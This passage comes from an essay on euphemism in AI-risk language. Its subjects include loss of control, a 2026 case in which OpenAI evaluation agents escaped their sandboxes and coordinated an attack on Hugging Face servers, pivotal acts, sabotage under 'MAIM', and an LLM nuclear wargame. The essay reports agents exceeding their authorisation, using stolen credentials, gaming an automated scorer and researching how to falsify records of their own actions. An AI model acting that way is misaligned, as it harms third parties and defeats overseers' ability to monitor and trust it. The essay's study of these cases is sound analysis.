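On their scale, extinction costs 550 trillion dollars, or roughly 69,000 dollars for each person alive. The scale is logarithmic, so a disaster costing 30 billion dollars scores about 71 out of 100, while extinction scores 100. The reference point is money, much as it was missiles in Krauthammer's example, and deaths count only through the dollar value assigned to them. The method also omits futures in which people survive without power, which the researchers considered too uncertain to include. In their defence, they chose dollars because economists have already estimated the cost of wars, hurricanes and blackouts, and they call the measure imperfect. They also make the top of the scale clear by printing the words "humanity as a whole becoming extinct" beside the chart.

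*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) is less direct. It adopts the Safety Report's definition and adds in a footnote that permanent loss of control need not lead to extinction or catastrophe, but is likely to bring "less than ideal futures". The footnote immediately explains that these range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, but "less than ideal" is still a clear euphemism for either.

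### Control that nobody gains

These definitions leave "control" undefined. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control depends on whether people can do what they want, not whether they can command a machine. They point out that a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry.

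The paper lists four requirements for control. People must be able to set and change goals, they need a working loop of observing, deciding and acting, they need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the parts of their organisation must not pursue conflicting goals. If any of these fails, people lose some control, even if no AI gains it. One of the paper's examples is a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The judges may no longer be able to reach reliable verdicts, even though no AI is running the court or trying to.

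This corrects the impression, which the ordinary phrase encourages, that control passes from people to a machine. The word "loss" can also mislead by suggesting an accident, when people may have given control away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts scenarios in which people passively cede control as loss of control, and notes that people could also cause it by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

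The drawback of Chin and colleagues' definition is its breadth. They conclude that the potential for losing control has existed for a long time, and their examples of AI at odds with its owner's goals include an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy. When one term covers both this chatbot and human extinction, a listener learns very little from it about how worried to be. Chin and colleagues partly address this by insisting that people always ask who has lost control, and at what level.

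The paper uses *entity* for anyone or anything that can set goals, including a person, a company or humanity as a whole. One way for an entity to lose control completely is by "ceasing to exist", which for humanity means that everyone is dead. The paper does not hide this, and where it discusses autonomous weapons it puts "killing combatants" next to its own abstract label. The wording is general because it has to cover dissolved committees as well as people, but this leaves readers to work out when it means death.

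### Takeover, disempowerment, extinction

Writers often use these words almost interchangeably with "loss of control". Restating them shows how much they differ.

| Term | Plain restatement | Do people die? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system | Left open |
| AI takeover | AI systems overpower humanity and hold power themselves | Left open |
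| Disempowerment | People can no longer command resources or influence what happens | Left open |
| Extinction | Every human being dies | Yes, everyone |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI takeover as the risk that advanced AI might be misaligned and "able to overpower humanity". It treats a human takeover, by whoever controls a superintelligence, as a separate danger, so the word "takeover" alone does not specify whether an AI or a human takes control. The word also does not imply mass death, which is why Christiano gave separate figures for takeover and mass death.

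"Disempowerment" usually suggests that people survive, but their lives could be very different. Chin and colleagues report an analysis by Bales (2024) that distinguishes *domination*, where AI systems actively exercise power over people; *incapacitation*, where people can no longer get what they want; and *disenfranchisement*, where AI systems play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Someone could live comfortably under disenfranchisement but miserably under domination.

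The phrase "loss of control" is not necessarily evasive. Barrett and colleagues describe a view on which losing control of an AI is a harm in itself, whatever happens next. Someone who holds this view is worried about losing power, so they have no reason to mention deaths. The more common view is that loss of control is dangerous because of what it may lead to. A speaker who holds that view and expects deaths should say so, since the phrase alone does not convey that expectation.

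"Extinction" is the only one of the four words that means everyone dies. But it doesn't specify who or what kills them, and people also use it for what happened to the dinosaurs. All four words also leave out the company that built the system. This may be reasonable when discussing a hypothetical future, because nobody knows which company it would be, but everybody knew which company it was in the summer of 2026.

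### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack by having AI agents try to break into test software inside closed environments that were supposed to have no open internet connection. The agents got out and, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

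OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

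Neither this break-in nor the ones Anthropic disclosed caused mass casualties, so the criticism that soft language hides deaths does not apply to them. But soft language can also obscure who acted and who is responsible.

Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. It did under the European code, because it could not reliably direct its agents, but not under the Safety Report, because the two companies stopped the activity within two weeks. Chin and colleagues' questions lead to a more informative answer, which is that OpenAI lost control of its agents and Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers, but humanity did not lose control of its future.

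The episode made part of the Safety Report out of date. The report had concluded in February that existing agents could not sustain long autonomous operations and often lost track of their progress, but five months later hundreds of agents worked together for days.

### "Incident", "attack" and "rogue"

OpenAI (2026) first announced its involvement on 21 July, under the headline "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The headline presents the two companies as partners and omits that OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI was more direct in the text below, where it wrote that its models had used stolen credentials and tried to cheat, and called the event unprecedented.

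OpenAI and METR published their findings on 26 August. AFP covered METR's report, while Fortune (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered both.

| Source | Wording | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | "security incident", "anomalous activity" | Nobody |
| OpenAI, 26 August | "dangerous actions that no human directed" | AI agents |
| METR | "hacking incident", "attack", "unsanctioned" | AI agents |
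| AFP | "Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack" | AI agents |
| Fortune | "rogue AI incident", "launched a cyberattack" | AI agents |
| Axios | "missed and failed to act on several warning signs" | OpenAI |

These few phrases come from longer documents, and nobody has counted how often each source used them, so we can't conclude from them that companies in general prefer soft words and reporters harsh ones. But they show that a writer can call the event an attack and still leave the company out.

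METR's report naturally has agents as the subject of its sentences, because it is about what agents did. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains in a summary with the same title that the agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

METR also discloses that OpenAI could redact non-public information, and that METR made corrections and edited things such as emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's feedback. The published text still uses the word "attack". METR says its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

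Axios instead reported on the warnings that OpenAI missed. According to OpenAI's later account, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was, and OpenAI resumed its tests. The phrase "security incident during model evaluation" was therefore incomplete, because the behaviour had begun in training about two months before.

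In August, OpenAI described the danger more bluntly, calling the models' actions "misaligned" and the whole incident a "warning shot". The second term is inaccurate, because a warning shot is meant to miss and this attack hit Hugging Face. The phrase "no human directed" can also mislead. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had told them to hack something and had deliberately reduced the safeguards that normally make its models refuse.

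A plain restatement would be: "OpenAI told AI agents to hack test software, with some of their usual safeguards off. The agents escaped and spent days breaking into another company's servers, which nobody had told them to do. OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs of the problem, but the company went on testing." This version names the people who made decisions without claiming that anyone intended the result. But in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach warns that plain language can make an inaccurate report easier to read but "cannot make the report accurate".

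Some of those facts, including the agents' motive, are still uncertain. In its August post, OpenAI called agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Both explanations involve cheating on a test, but OpenAI and METR described the motive differently even though both had access to the records.

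### Misconfigured tests and breakouts

Coverage of Anthropic's case uses a different pair of words, "breached" and "breakouts". At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's report "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026). Defense One (2026) refers to "the July breakouts involving Anthropic and OpenAI".

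"Breakout" implies that a model forced its way through a barrier, but if people misconfigured the test, they may have left a way out that required no force. "Breakout" therefore directs attention to the model's abilities, and "misconfigured" to a mistake in setting up the test, though without identifying who made it. These explanations call for different fixes. A company that believes its model broke through a working barrier will want a stronger one, but if the company forgot to close a connection, it needs better checks on its own staff and contractors. "Breached", the verb in Anadolu's headline, is accurate in either case.

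### What "rogue" assumes

The case for cautious words is strongest against "rogue", which suggests that the agents had abandoned their instructions to pursue a purpose of their own. In July Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many of the agents METR studied had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score. An agent that goes to absurd lengths to pass a test is dangerous, but it has not obviously rebelled, and Greenblatt writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

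Cautious descriptions can be wrong too. The same Fortune article said the AI "didn't know it was hacking". OpenAI has since published extracts from the reasoning text its agents wrote as they worked. One includes the words "We're attacking third-party HF" and then describes this as "arguably unauthorized". METR found other agents that joined the attack after recognising it was outside their assigned task. It also found agents researching ways to falsify the records of their own actions, mostly to fool the automated scorer.

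We can use "attack" and "broke into" without settling any of this. Someone who breaks into a school at night to see how the examiners mark has still broken in, whatever his motive. The Safety Report similarly defines "deception" by its effect on other people's beliefs, without assuming that an AI system has any inner experience. A writer could define "rogue" just as narrowly, as acting outside one's authorisation, but most readers would still understand it in its everyday sense.

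"Rogue" also blames the agent in a way that can excuse the company, which the word's critics might overlook. Nick Leeson became known as a "rogue trader" after his hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, but the bank had let him both make trades and settle them, which made the losses much easier to hide. In the same way, "rogue AI" can make a failure of supervision sound like a betrayal. "Misaligned" carries some of the same risk. LaCroix and colleagues' blunter alternative, a design defect, would point back to the manufacturer.

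In the title *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) uses "attack" for what the agents did and "accidental" to indicate that OpenAI did not intend it. "Accidental" leaves open whether OpenAI was careless, which depends on the warnings it missed and not on the agents' motives.

Vivid language can also distort what happened to the agents. Defense One wrote that they were "even sacrificing themselves" as they attacked Hugging Face. Greenblatt uses the word "sacrificial", in quotation marks, for agents that deliberately ended their runs early so that others could learn how the scorer worked, which meant giving up their own chance to pass a test. The nuclear strategists had likewise applied the language of human death to machines when they used the term "fratricide".

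## Pivotal act and other terms for the use of force

Some people who fear losing control of AI think that somebody will have to stop everyone else from building it, perhaps by force. They call such an intervention a *pivotal act*. Others, who expect governments to intervene, have borrowed terms such as "deterrence" and "escalation ladder" from nuclear strategy. Unlike "P(doom)" and "takeoff", which describe harm that speakers fear, these terms can describe harm that speakers are prepared to do to other people, which brings them closer to the language Cohn studied.

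### A guarded definition

Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on alignment for Arbital, a reference site. Its entry *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The obvious example is an act that permanently prevents a misaligned superintelligence from killing everyone. "Pivotal" originally covered catastrophes as well, but in late 2021 researchers narrowed it to good events because they had no clear way to talk about "winning" actions.

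Arbital's entry on "pivotal act" calls it a "guarded" term, meaning that people should resist stretching it. For example, a funder who worries about extinction might offer grants for AI safety, and a researcher might prefer to write about self-driving lorries and unemployment because that paper is much easier to finish. He could argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Each step is possible, but lorry drivers' jobs are only one of many influences on growth. Arbital calls this a bait and switch, because the applicant uses the danger of extinction to get money for work that would hardly affect it.

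A metaphor about a deck of cards illustrates the boundary between pivotal acts and merely desirable ones. Someone deals cards until an ace appears. A red ace stands for a good superintelligence and a black ace for a fatal one. An act that raises the chance that this ace is red from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal, while one that raises it from 50 to 51 per cent is highly desirable but not pivotal.

The definition was therefore meant to exclude trivial research, not to conceal violence. But it classifies events by their effect on the state of the world in a billion years. One of the entry's examples is a mass malfunction in which robotic cars deliberately run over pedestrians. This does not count as an existential catastrophe, because "Humanity buries its dead, picks itself up, and moves on". The entry mentions the deaths plainly, but under its definition they matter only if they alter the distant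 future.

The 2021 change also made a good result part of the term's definition. If a company destroys its rivals' computers, kills a thousand people and leaves the danger as great as before, it has not performed a pivotal act. Someone who asks "Should we attempt a pivotal act?" therefore describes the plan by the result its supporters hope for. It would be more useful to ask whether to attempt something that might save everyone or might kill a thousand people without reducing the danger.

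### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the chips on which companies train and run most advanced AI. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (Yudkowsky, 2022), he argues that the first group to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have only a short time before others built it too. Because a misaligned system built by one of those others could destroy the world, he says the first group must use its own system to prevent that. He also argues that no system weak enough to be harmless could do this. He therefore uses "burn all GPUs" to test proposals for making AI safe, asking whether they could align a system powerful enough to shut down all the GPUs in the world, and says that many clever-sounding ones fail.

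He doesn't recommend burning them. He writes that all known pivotal acts are "outside the Overton Window", the range of policies people can propose without seeming extreme, and that he expects them to stay there. He therefore picked an example he could disown. If anyone is outraged, he can reply that he doesn't advocate it and that it is only "a mild overestimate" of the power required. He adds that he couldn't deny advocating it if it were not an overestimate.

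This is less secretive than it may sound. Yudkowsky does not say that he is refusing to name other acts, and his example shows plainly how drastic the act would be, but he never identifies one that he would actually choose. LaCroix and colleagues criticised speakers who use a loaded word and keep the option of denying its ordinary meaning. Yudkowsky keeps a similar option, but tells readers in advance how he will use it.

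*AGI Ruin* is also explicit about death. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of "killing more than one billion people". He says this to show how little he is asking of alignment research, because he expects everyone to die otherwise. The comparison is hardly euphemistic, though a reader may find it monstrous, as James Newman found Kahn's.

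### Who would do what to whom

A plain restatement of the forceful kind of pivotal act might read: "The first company to build a powerful enough AI would use it to stop everyone else in the world from building one, for example by destroying their computers. It would do this without asking them or their governments for permission, and nobody knows how many people would be hurt."

"Pivotal act" conveys almost none of this. It omits the company, its rivals and their lack of consent, and "pivotal" sounds like praise. The act would put at risk anyone who tried to defend the computers or relied on them, such as patients whose hospitals use GPUs to analyse scans, and everyone else if the AI turned out to be misaligned. By this test, "pivotal act" is a stronger candidate for a euphemism than "takeoff" or "loss of control", which at least suggest that something may be happening too fast or going wrong.

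The argument for the term "pivotal act" is that it also covers acts that harm nobody. One example on Arbital is making people much more intelligent than anyone alive today. In another example, an AI copies the minds of fifty researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal, so that they have time to solve the alignment problem. At that speed, each could do about 27 years of thinking in a day. "Use of force" would misdescribe both acts, and no ordinary phrase covers them as well as burning GPUs.

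One entry on the same list allows for violence. It is an AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case" with "only acceptable amounts of collateral damage", and the entry does not specify how much is acceptable, or to whom. Even the fifty researchers might not remain peaceful. In the discussion of a post by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, someone who liked the idea of copying minds suggested that the copies could monitor AI projects around the world and intervene "in a more surgical way" than by mass destruction of property. That may well be less destructive, but nuclear strategists also used "surgical" for attacks that would have killed millions. The person who made the suggestion did not say what the copies would do to a project that refused to stop.

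The neutral definition also prevents misunderstanding only among people who know it. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a LessWrong post, suggests that most people picked the term up from context and never read the definition. If the examples they heard were burning GPUs and melting chip factories, they probably learned it as a name for forcibly shutting down other people's AI projects. "Pivotal act" is a technical term when a speaker means the whole category, but it is a euphemism when the speaker means a forcible shutdown, because naming the act plainly would give more information and remove the ambiguity.

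### Critch's objection

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022), Critch set out an argument that he had heard from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

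Critch accepts the first two claims, except that in the second he would say "the world" lets the projects continue. He denies that the third follows, because the group does not have to do everything itself. Long before it built AGI, it could show influential outsiders what its systems could do, and those outsiders could help regulate the technology.

Critch also thinks that merely intending to carry out such an act does harm. A company with this plan would have to hire people willing to take a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. They would work badly with other institutions and, as the company grew, begin to distrust one another. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them. Rivals would learn of the plan from former employees, fear for their own safety and take greater risks to build AGI first. These are predictions, and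 Critch gives no example of a company that suffered these effects. He was glad to report that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to have such plans.

His own language is plainer than the term he criticises. He writes of shutting down projects "forcibly (even if nonviolently)", and lists hacking, physical sabotage, mass media campaigns and threats. His physical example is tiny robots that destroy hardware "without (directly) harming any humans". By adding "directly", he concedes that the robots might harm people indirectly.

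Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet, but that AI companies should not plan this. He disagrees with supporters of pivotal acts largely about who should act, which the term does not specify.

Critch also complains about jokes that some AI company should "just melt all the chip fabs" (factories). People told him this at gatherings, then said when he pressed them that of course they did not mean it, but he had met at least a dozen people who did. An outsider cannot tell the two groups apart, and Critch worried that such jokes could badly frighten people as AI became more powerful. The joking tone that makes it easier to mention a danger when discussing p(doom) makes it easier here to propose an attack and then withdraw the proposal.

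### The replies, and an "AI immune system"

One reader replied that supporters of pivotal acts were much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading governments or the United Nations to do anything, and had not made a logical mistake. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the reader wrote. If that pessimism is right, Critch's alternative may leave nobody to act.

Critch tried to make the alternative more concrete two months later, in *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes*. He proposed that many states and companies could together achieve what a single act was supposed to. His simplified example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices emits electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI.

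Yudkowsky replied by asking who would monitor every computer in the world under Critch's proposal, what violence they would use against countries that refused, and whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary", and he referred Critch to Orwell's essay on political language. He thought Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer.

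Yudkowsky, the main promoter of "pivotal act", reasonably accused Critch, its leading critic, of using a euphemism. "Immune system" suggests health, and "physically shut down" leaves out what happens to anybody nearby. Another reader, who worked on hardware and software systems, believed that such pulse devices still rely on explosives. He compared the network to one of intercontinental missiles with small warheads, and observed that the description "now has a different tone". He also asked whether the network would fire into China or Russia if it detected a rogue AI there. Some such devices use microwaves instead of explosives, but his question about foreign territory applies to all of them. Critch had said that the example needed a lot more detail and that his subject was how multiple institutions could act together. But Yudkowsky's questions were about consent, which was supposed to be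 the advantage of Critch's approach.

A further reply distinguished two meanings of "safer": being less likely to cause a disaster oneself, and making a disaster less likely overall. During the Covid pandemic, American regulators blocked tests, which reduced the harm from faulty tests but did much more harm through the lack of testing. Similarly, a company that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster may be more likely to happen. The same person objected to making the subject shameful, because nobody would have thought such an act through if it proved necessary.

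There is good reason to discuss drastic acts, but that is less obviously a reason to keep the term "pivotal act". A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of the term's meaning wanted to drop it, arguing that it draws an artificial line between kinds of action and encourages people to think of heroic ones, although people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways. This is Cohn's deeper criticism, which concerns the concept rather than its tone. If fifty acts each reduced the danger by one percentage point, none would meet the definition, even if together they removed half the danger. Nobody has tested whether people who use the term overlook such combinations.

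### Decisive strategic advantage

A group that could carry out a pivotal act by force would probably have a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and other resources that is large enough to allow "complete world domination". The definition is far blunter than the term, which sounds like management jargon.

The term usefully distinguishes being able to dominate the world from doing it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, and it did not conquer everyone else, whether or not it could have. But "able to take over the world" makes the same distinction in plainer words. It also prompts listeners to ask who would be able to, which matters because Bostrom's term can apply to a government, a company or an AI system.

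The more recent *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the idea further. It distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries but they can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which they cannot retaliate. The paper explains both terms, and the difference matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to attack. Its comparison of a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs is less informative, because it does not mention how many Aztecs died.

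### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival might lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. Each state would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to succeeding, and, knowing this, states would hesitate to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

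The name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" is misleadingly mild, and its acronym, MAIM, is misleadingly harsh. A malfunction is normally a fault that a machine develops by itself, but here a foreign government breaks the machine on purpose. "Sabotage", which the paper uses freely elsewhere, would be more accurate. The acronym is a dysphemism, since to maim is to mutilate a living body, and the paper writes of "maiming attacks" on projects. Cohn noticed that strategists also described missiles as if they were alive when they spoke of their "survivability". The strategist Donald Brennan coined "MAD" to suggest that the doctrine was insane, whereas the inventors of MAIM chose the name themselves for an arrangement they want to preserve.

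They describe five steps by which a state could disable a rival's project.

| Step | What the attacking state would do | Who might be hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spy on AI developers, for example through their phones and office messages | Probably nobody physically |
| Covert sabotage | Use hackers, or employees it has planted or extorted, to damage training data, models or chip factories | The employees it threatens |
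| Overt cyberattack | Disable a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant | Anyone who needs the same electricity, such as hospital patients |
| Kinetic attack | Attack data centres or their power plants physically | Technicians, guards, plant workers and neighbours |
| Broader hostilities | Attack many data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI | Possibly millions, if the result is a nuclear war |

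The last column is an inference from the other two, because the chapter on MAIM mentions no deaths at the sites. The chapter proposes measures to "limit collateral damage" and recommends "city avoidance", which means building data centres in remote places so that an attack would not endanger cities. It also warns against a conflict that ends in "the annihilation of populations". It addresses deaths on the scale of a city or a country, but not the deaths of people working at a site when a missile hits it. In its discussion of terrorism, by contrast, the paper reports that the Tokyo subway attack of 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000.

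The chapter compares covert sabotage with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and is not known to have killed anyone. But assassins killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. The five steps do not include assassination, although the chapter suggests collecting information on the professional activities of scientists at AI companies.

This language can be fairly defended. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary and recommend better cyberattacks partly to avoid them. "City avoidance" would also protect people better here than it did in nuclear planning, where fallout from attacks on remote silos could still have killed millions. A conventional missile that hits a data centre in a desert produces no fallout. They also avoid euphemism for the disaster they want to prevent, which they call "omnicide", the killing of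 everyone.

"Kinetic" is harder to defend. Soldiers use it to distinguish bombs and bullets from hacking, but "physical" draws the same distinction without distancing readers from the violence. The paper's own summary refers to "physical damage".

### The word "airstrike"

Yudkowsky had written about the same kind of attack two years earlier without using such terms. In a March 2023 article in *Time* titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on training large AI systems. If a country outside the agreement broke the ban, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a "full nuclear exchange".

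The *Time* article makes clear who would attack, what they would attack and with what, while readers of *Superintelligence Strategy* can work this out only after learning that a "maiming" action above the "kinetic threshold" may involve a missile. The texts differ partly because Yudkowsky was recommending a policy to the public, while Hendrycks and colleagues were mainly predicting what states would do. Yudkowsky's plain wording is also much easier to argue with, because an opponent can immediately ask whether a ban on AI is worth a war.

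Yudkowsky names the weapon plainly, but he mentions only the building it would hit and not the people working there. The word "rogue" also makes them sound like outlaws before anyone has heard their side. "Nuclear exchange" is a strategists' phrase that makes the burning of cities sound like a trade.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

If strategic language makes violence easier to choose, it might also affect language models, since they learned from text that includes the strategists' writing. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

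Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They chose the actions from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from Kahn's, that ran from complete surrender to thermonuclear launch. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, without numbers to show which were more extreme. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's action with a more violent one and told only that model.

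*New Scientist* reported that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Payne found that full strategic nuclear attacks were rare, but that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. The reasoning he quotes treats each move as a means to an advantage, in a tone similar to the one Cohn described. In one example, a model writes that its rival "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit".

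But the experiment cannot show that this way of talking caused the choices, because Payne varied the opponents, crises and deadlines but not the vocabulary. To test the effect of the language, he would have needed to run the same crises with the same options worded in two ways, for example as a "limited strike" and as a strike that would kill about 100,000 people. The models may have chosen nuclear weapons for some other reason, for example because their instructions or training led them to try to win the game, and produced strategic reasoning because people usually write about such decisions that way. Payne himself asks whether the models' stated reasons inform their decisions or "merely accompany them", and Cohn had a similar suspicion about the reasons governments give.

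GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when there was no deadline and won 75 per cent of them when there was one. With a deadline, it changed from apparent passivity to a willingness to use strategic nuclear weapons. It chose from the same ladder of options in both cases, so the wording of the options cannot explain the change.

Wording may still have some effect. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and were highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. The missing comparison is therefore worth running, and would be much easier to run on models than on strategists. A positive result would still only concern models, whereas Cohn claimed that people can lose their fear of nuclear war as they learn the words.

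## Acceptable risk thresholds

A *risk threshold* is a stated level of risk or capability beyond which a developer or regulator says that something must change. Companies use the term when they write down how they will decide whether to release a dangerous AI model. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such thresholds. The idea comes from older industries, whose regulators have argued over the numbers for half a century.

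*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses "risk threshold" more narrowly, for a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. It uses *capability threshold* for a limit on what a model can do, and points out that OpenAI's first framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". The number of people a model might kill depends partly on its abilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it and how well everyone else has prepared.

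### The person next to the reactor

Hossein Nourbakhsh's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (NRC, 2025) recounts how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came to answer the question "how safe is safe enough?" In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it, and engineers had no method for calculating the risk from an ordinary reactor until a 1975 study. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety drew up trial limits. The Commission invited public comments, evaluated a version for two years and adopted its final goals in 1986.

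The Commission's first goal was that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", for which it set two numerical limits. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the limit on the risk of cancer death is 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes. Accidents then killed roughly one American in 2,000 each year, so the first limit comes to about one in two million a year. The Commission later endorsed a benchmark of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year of reactor operation.

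Both health limits apply to one person's chance of dying, not to how many people die together. The advisory committee noticed in 1985 that this is true even of the cancer limit, which doesn't depend on how many people live near the plant. A reactor with a hundred thousand neighbours is allowed to impose the same risk on each of them as a reactor with a hundred.

The committee's 1980 trial version had counted deaths. It assumed that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, a little more than a large reactor generates in a year. For the same amount of electricity, it proposed that a nuclear plant cause no more than ten delayed cancer deaths, and preferably fewer than two. It would have made plants spend up to $1 million to prevent each delayed death and $5 million to prevent each early one. It also gave extra weight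 to accidents that kill many people at once by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, a "risk aversion coefficient", so that 1,000 early deaths in one accident counted as about 4,000. The final goals still compared nuclear power with other ways of generating electricity, but without numbers, and their numerical limits gave no extra weight to large accidents.

The nuclear safety goals are also less complete than people who cite them as a model may assume. The 1983 version left out sabotage because nobody had a basis for measuring its risk, yet many AI thresholds concern deliberate misuse. In 1986 the Commission proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should be less likely than one in a million per year of operation, but it did not define a large release. Its staff tried for several years to define it, then gave up in 1993 after finding that any definition would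 make the limit far stricter than the limits on deaths. Like many p(doom)s, the proposal gave a precise probability for an undefined event. The goals also guide the people who write the regulations, and do not by themselves decide whether a particular plant gets a licence.

### Risks that the British tolerate

British regulators sort risks into three regions, a scheme that *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, traces to a 1992 document on nuclear power. In the nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly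 disproportionate to the benefit.

To compare costs with benefits, regulators need to put a monetary value on preventing deaths. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses about £1 million as the "value for preventing a fatality". If a safety measure reduces the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, it prevents one death a year on average, and the figure implies that it is worth £10 for each of them. HSE explains that the figure is neither the value of a real person's life nor the compensation for losing one, so a franker term such as "the price of a life" would be less accurate.

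Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants, observe that HSE's document sets clear boundaries for the risk to one person but offers only guidance on the risk to groups. For a major industrial site, the guidance treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected more often than once in 5,000 years. Regulators later estimated that about 50 of the country's roughly 1,400 such sites exceeded this limit.

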